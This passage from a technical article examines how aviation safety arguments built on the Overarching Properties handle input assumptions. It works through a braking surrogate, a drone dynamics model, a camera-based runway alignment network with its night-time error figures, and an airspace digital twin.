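Missing rows are harder to find, but landing records can reveal some of them. If landings on one surface become steadily longer than predicted while every row still passes its check, the table probably lacks an assumption, perhaps about rubber deposits on the runway. This method works for gradual changes that affect many landings, but not for a rare combination like the one on the 737 MAX, where the first clear evidence may be a serious incident. The Lion Air aircraft had such an incident on the flight before it crashed. After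 landing, the captain reported the disagreeing airspeed and altitude displays to an engineer, but the aircraft flew again with the fault still present.

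## How published aircraft safety arguments use assumptions

An authority needs both an assumption table and an argument connecting the assumptions and their evidence to a safety claim before it can approve the braking surrogate. Researchers have published several such arguments for aircraft components, built around three general properties called the Overarching Properties.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

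The Overarching Properties grew out of an FAA workshop in December 2015. Its participants wanted to condense the detailed objectives of existing standards into a short set that would suit any technology. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) gives the wording the working group settled on. If a product has all three properties, an authority should be able to approve it.

| Property | What it requires | Where input assumptions enter | Braking surrogate |
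|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended behaviour (roughly, the written requirements) correctly and completely captures what stakeholders need | The requirements have to state the conditions of use | The requirements state whether crews need predictions on slush |
| Correctness | The finished component meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions | The tests have to represent those conditions | The test landings include slush |
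| Innocuity | Anything in the component beyond the requirements has no impact that compromises the safety assessment | Some inputs will lie outside the requirements or the tests | An unforeseen surface does not lead crews to trust a wrong distance |

Holloway defines foreseeable operating conditions as the external and internal conditions of use, "encompassing all known normal and abnormal conditions", so they are wider than an ODD. The illustrative ODD for the braking surrogate excludes jammed flaps, but a Correctness argument still has to cover them because they are a known abnormal condition. Engineers would have to write a requirement for what the crew see when the flaps jam, such as the distance from the conservative table, and show that the system meets it.

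The definition covers which conditions occur but not how often. If an airline's wet landings rise from 5% to 40%, it stays within the same foreseeable operating conditions, but the surrogate's guarantee may no longer be strong enough. Engineers therefore have to include in the requirements any limit on the mix of conditions, such as the 11% limit on wet landings. Otherwise a reviewer could confirm that the tests include every condition without asking how often each one occurs.

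The word "known" leaves another gap, because Correctness does not cover rubber deposits if nobody has realised that they lengthen the stopping distance. Daw and Holloway assigned this problem to Innocuity in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025). They wrote that where inputs have no fixed bounds, the argument must explain how the system stays safe on inputs beyond those tested.

The framework also lets applicants assume, without justification, that stakeholders know enough to express their needs. Its three properties do not cover how engineers carry out the safety assessment, so a mistake there, such as Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS, could go undetected in an otherwise sound argument. Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient.

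### A drone's on-board dynamics model

In 2021, engineers at Raytheon Technologies and Pratt & Whitney worked with NASA researchers on an argument for a component much like the braking surrogate. *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, by Daw, Beecher and colleagues, describes a drone that uses a model of its own motion to steer away from obstacles. A detailed off-board model, which serves as the reference model, predicts that motion accurately but needs too much memory and takes an unpredictable amount of time. A simpler on-board model produces its predictions on a fixed schedule, with a limited loss of accuracy.

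The argument uses the Friendly Argument Notation, a text format in which each claim comes with its reasoning, its premises and definitions of the important terms. Intent has five premises:

- The reference model is highly accurate.
- The on-board model represents the drone's motion as accurately as the controller needs.
- Engineers specify that accuracy by comparison with the reference model, separately for each output.
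- The requirements deal correctly and completely with abnormal inputs and numerical instability.
- The requirements cover the limits on memory and time.

The argument for correctness has three premises, which are that the finished software meets the requirements for accuracy, robustness, and memory and time. A lower-level argument supports the accuracy premise. Engineers choose test cases that span the whole flight envelope, run the on-board model on them, and identify every output whose error exceeds a conservative margin. They then show that each of these outputs is harmless. Suppose the margin for turn rate is 2 degrees per second and the on-board model is off by 3 degrees per second at one test point. Engineers may still accept the model if analysis shows that the drone would steer safely with that error.

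The reference model's accuracy depends on which flights the engineers have measured. They first build the model from the stakeholders' requirements and use it as a specification for the drone. They then calibrate it with data from tests of the drone, and develop the on-board version last. If all the tests took place in calm air, comparing the two models in gusts would show only that they agree with each other.

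Daw and colleagues define this drone's foreseeable operating conditions as its flight envelope, which narrows the claim. They define the envelope by maximum speed and load factor (lift divided by weight) at a given air density, yet they expect the on-board model to allow for weather, faults and physical deterioration. A drone with a chipped propeller can fly in the middle of its envelope and still respond differently from the drone the engineers tested. The overview diagram includes premises labelled for environmental and operating conditions, but the paper does not give their wording.

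The researchers derived six premises for Innocuity from reasons why behaviour outside the requirements might be dangerous. Most concern known problems that the developers left unfixed and side effects of the way they built the model. The requirements or tests must address the side effects, and the safety assessment must find all the consequences acceptable. The last premise is that the software does not use technologies that commonly cause unintended behaviour, and the paper lists machine learning among these.

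That premise is true of this on-board model, which uses simplified physics. But the researchers also note that engineers could build such a model from lookup tables, linear approximations or a neural network. For a neural network, the last premise would be false. Daw and colleagues say the argument is still valid without it, because its main purpose is to show reviewers that the applicant has considered common problems. A learned version would nevertheless need additional premises:

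| Property | Premise for the physics-based model | What a learned version would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The reference model is highly accurate | Evidence of its accuracy wherever it generates training examples |
| Intent | The on-board model is as accurate as the controller needs | A statement of whether the limit applies to every input or to a share of them, and under which input distribution |
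| Intent | The requirements cover abnormal inputs | A requirement for inputs that are within range but in unfamiliar combinations |
| Correctness | Test cases span the flight envelope | Evidence about the inputs between test cases, and test data kept apart from training data |
| Correctness | The software handles abnormal inputs | A monitor with a measured miss rate |
| Innocuity | Requirements and tests deal with side effects such as numerical instability | A search for side effects of learning, such as errors where training examples are sparse |
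| Innocuity | The software does not use machine learning | A replacement premise about how the developers controlled the data and the training |

The memory and timing premises could stay as they are, because an ordinary network performs the same number of operations for every input. The accuracy premise would need the most work. In a physics-based model, the equations determine how the output changes between two test points, so engineers can often calculate the largest error between them. A network, however, could pass tests at every edge of the envelope and still have large errors inside it. Proofs over whole boxes of inputs or a statistical limit like the Airbus one could address this problem, but the statistical limit would add an assumption about the input distribution that the physics-based argument does not need.

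### A camera system that steers the aircraft after touchdown

The FAA has sponsored a series of GE studies on safety arguments for components that contain neural networks. The latest, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026), considers a hypothetical system that aligns an aircraft with the runway centreline after touchdown.

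Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate channel. In each channel, an input filter rejects unsuitable images, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. A pilot can override the autopilot in only one of the system's two versions. A failure could be catastrophic in both, so the researchers assume level A. EASA does not plan to accept learned components at that level at first.

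For Intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable. The development data, which the researchers treat as equivalent to detailed software requirements, must suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect examples. For Correctness, engineers must train the network appropriately and verify it on separate qualification data. For Innocuity, the safety assessment must identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable impact, and requirements must mitigate each one.

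The Correctness argument depends heavily on the qualification data. In an earlier phase, Paul, Prince and colleagues applied a first version of the argument to networks that monitor a backup battery for a flight recorder (*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, 2023). That version replaces "correct under foreseeable operating conditions" with "correct on the qualification data" and adds a separate premise that these data represent the conditions. The researchers conceded that this premise may be impossible to guarantee when conditions vary continuously, as temperature and light do. Their own training data were narrow, since they trained the network that estimates the battery's charge on data from only one of four laboratory batteries.

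In 2026, Paul and colleagues acknowledged that the foreseeable operating conditions are, for most practical purposes, unbounded. The network may therefore receive a valid image unlike any in its training data and give a wrong answer, and the component has no other information to help it recognise the mistake. The 2023 argument relied on the component's own requirements to mitigate every failure. The 2026 argument also allows mitigation through requirements on the downstream component, in this case the flight management system.

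The argument also assumes that the upstream camera unit processes images in exactly the same way during development, qualification and service, which engineers verify separately from the network. The development and qualification datasets also have to be logically independent, so that developers cannot tune the network to the qualification data. But independent datasets can still have the same gaps. For example, if both come from the same simulated runway, neither contains any other runway.

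### Night images and the input filter

Paul and colleagues give two examples of failure conditions for the network. In a robustness failure, noise or distortion that was missing from the training data leads to a wrong answer. An out-of-distribution failure occurs when the inputs change over time, for example because of a new sensor or a different calibration. They list its effect as the filter rejecting the images and the network producing no output, which assumes that the filter works. The researchers say their list is incomplete. An obvious addition is the case where the filter accepts an unfamiliar image.

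Rejecting images can also be dangerous. The safety assessment classes both the loss of all three channels and a misleading result from all three as catastrophic. When a monitor rejects the braking surrogate's output, the crew can use a table or go around. But an aircraft already rolling along the runway without a pilot needs another way to steer if its images are rejected, and the example requirements do not specify one.

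The report's error figures, which can be used to test the argument, come from a public Stanford dataset recorded in a flight simulator with a Cessna 208B on a single runway. A camera on the right wing took one image per second in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. The developers trained one network for each condition and a fifth on all 179,327 training images. The GE study uses the fifth. The mean squared errors below combine sideways distance and angle, so they cannot be converted to metres.

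| Training images | Number | Morning error | Afternoon error | Overcast error | Night error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 44,786 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 44,879 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 44,544 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 45,118 | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 179,327 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all conditions has an average error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 by day. The filter is supposed to keep out images unlike the training data, but a quarter of the training images show the runway at night, so a filter that works as intended may admit night images despite the network's larger error on them. Guérin and colleagues described this problem, in which a familiar input produces a wrong output.

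The network trained only on afternoon images has a much larger error at night, 68.9, but a filter could reject night images because they differ from the training data. Adding images from the other conditions to the training data reduced the night error by more than three-quarters, but the filter could then no longer reject night images on that basis.

Collecting more night images might not help much. Night is already the largest group in the training data, and the network trained only on night images has a larger night error, 21.6. The image processing may contribute to this error. It crops each image, shrinks it to 128 by 256 pixels, divides it into 128 squares and replaces each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. It then shifts these values so that their mean is always 0.5. The camera unit does this before the image reaches the filter, so the filter cannot use overall brightness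 to recognise night.

The overall error also depends on how often the aircraft lands at night. About a quarter of the 26,396 test images are night scenes, and the average error across all the test images is about 6.4. For an operator that makes 80% of its landings at night, the average error would be about 13, even though every landing is within the foreseeable operating conditions.

The dataset contains only images from the right wing, so it provides no evidence for the other two channels. Their cameras, on the nose and left wing, would view the centreline from different positions.

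Testing the network against the example requirements would not reveal these problems. The requirements say that the network must compute the angle to the runway, but they set no limit on the error and do not mention sideways distance. They also apply during the approach, although every image comes from an aircraft on the ground. They were written to illustrate a method, not to specify a real product. Real requirements would need an error limit for each lighting condition. If the network exceeded the limit at night, engineers could exclude night from its ODD and enforce the exclusion with a clock and the airport's position, neither of which depends on the image.

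### When all three channels make the same mistake

One example requirement is that the flight management system must announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If dirt on one lens makes a single channel wrong, the other two still agree and could outvote it, although voting is not part of the requirement.

An error that all three channels share produces no disagreement. Suppose a strip of sealant beside the centreline reflects the aircraft's lights at night, and all three networks misidentify it as the centreline. They output the same wrong position, and the autopilot steers towards the sealant without an alert. Such errors are more likely if all three networks were trained on similar images and receive images processed in the same way.

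As with monitors that share a weakness, even a small overlap in the channels' errors greatly increases the risk. If each of three channels is dangerously wrong on one landing in 1,000 and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on one landing in a billion. If a tenth of each channel's errors come from conditions that cause errors in all three, they will be wrong together on about one landing in 10,000.

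The ten-cycle delay also lets the aircraft drift before the alert. At 60 knots, an aircraft pointing 2 degrees away from the centreline moves sideways at about 1.1 metres per second. It drifts about a metre before the alert if the system runs ten cycles per second, or 11 metres at the dataset's rate of one image per second. The version without a pilot also needs an automatic response to the alert, which the requirement does not define.

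Paul and colleagues describe the three channels as a simple example and acknowledge other ways to catch a wrong output. A different kind of sensor, such as satellite positioning, would make a shared error less likely. They also list several unsolved problems: how to define an abnormal input when inputs are complex, how to test efficiently whether a dataset is representative, and how to assign a network a failure probability, as engineers do for a sensor. The first two problems concern the input filter and the qualification data, so there is not yet an agreed form of evidence for the argument's main assumptions about inputs.

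### An airspace simulation with labelled assumptions

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, January 2026) presents an assurance case that makes individual assumptions easier to find. The case concerns the accuracy, rather than the safety, of a digital twin (a simulation based on operational data) of the UK airspace that aircraft use between airports. The twin is mainly used to train and test AI air traffic controllers and is not used on board aircraft.

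The digital twin predicts flight paths with BADA and learned corrections. To support a claim about descending Boeing 737-800s, the researchers compare the distributions of predicted and recorded airspeeds. They label their choice of airspeed as an assumption and justify it by saying that the model learns airspeed directly and that airspeed indicates distance travelled. The label lets a reviewer identify and challenge the choice. The drone argument instead puts its choice of flight envelope inside a definition, where a reviewer could easily miss it.

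Keane and colleagues also plan to check accuracy separately for each aircraft type and manoeuvre, which could expose a local weakness like the one in the night images. For live data, they plan to warn the AI controllers when traffic leaves the domain where predictions are trustworthy. The flight-path model's training data come from July to September 2019, so the team must still show that this period represents current traffic. The researchers do not yet claim to have assured the digital twin, and they describe the case as a map of the evidence they need to produce.

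### Should authorities approve aircraft systems by argument?

An authority has to use more judgement when it approves a system based on an argument than when it approves one based on a standard. The experts who wrote the standard have already agreed that its objectives are enough, so the authority only checks whether the applicant has met them. With the Overarching Properties, applicants also have to justify the objectives they propose, and the authority has to assess their reasoning.

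Daw and colleagues reported in 2021 that certifying agencies doubted whether such general properties were practical. Applicants could present arguments in any format, which might overwhelm reviewers, delay approvals and lead to inconsistent decisions. Daw and colleagues proposed using the properties only for parts of a system that existing standards do not suit, and creating a library of approved argument patterns. An authority would review the planned argument early and raise any objections, then review the completed argument with its evidence.

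It is unclear how far patterns can be reused. In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025) applied the properties to three machine-learning applications in aviation. The arguments shared some features, but their strategies differed because the technologies and uses differed. The researchers still favour arguments because authorities can compare how applicants handle similar technologies and identify the best practices.

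In 2025, Daw and Holloway responded to what they consider five mistaken beliefs about the properties. They argue that the properties' principles are neither new nor unfamiliar, because existing standards already aim for products that are properly specified, do what they should and do nothing they should not. They answer the complaint that the properties are too abstract by pointing to 14 case studies, five of which involve AI. They also argue that other industries could use the properties, because only a few passages in the official description are specific to aviation.

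Daw and Holloway also distinguish the properties from qualities such as robustness. Under Intent, an applicant would state how robust a component must be; under Correctness, show that it is that robust; and under Innocuity, deal with inputs beyond the tested range. They say the properties are incompatible with approval by checklist, and accept that authorities will need new processes and applicants a different way of working. They consider these changes necessary for technologies whose safety objectives experts have not yet agreed on.

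The case studies only partly answer the doubts about practicality. They show that engineers can write these arguments for realistic systems, but Daw and Holloway do not report that an authority approved any of the 14 systems on this basis, or that reviewers find more errors with an argument than with a checklist. They also chose not to cite the critics, to avoid embarrassing them, so readers cannot compare the replies with the original objections.

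In a second phase of GE's work on the battery monitor, researchers could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because the data were not representative enough, but they did establish Innocuity. Daw and Holloway count this as a success because the argument exposed a gap in the evidence. In the first phase, however, Paul and colleagues had derived Innocuity from Correctness and two other premises, which they called an ad hoc solution. Under that derivation, doubts about the data would also weaken the case for Innocuity, so a reviewer should ask what else supported it.

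Finding such problems takes several kinds of expertise. A specialist in arguments and a certification expert did most of the writing for the drone study, and Daw and colleagues expect applicants to need both while the method is new. For a learned component, the authority would also need someone who can compare the premises with the data. A reviewer who read only the premises of the runway alignment argument would not know that the network's error is several times larger at night.
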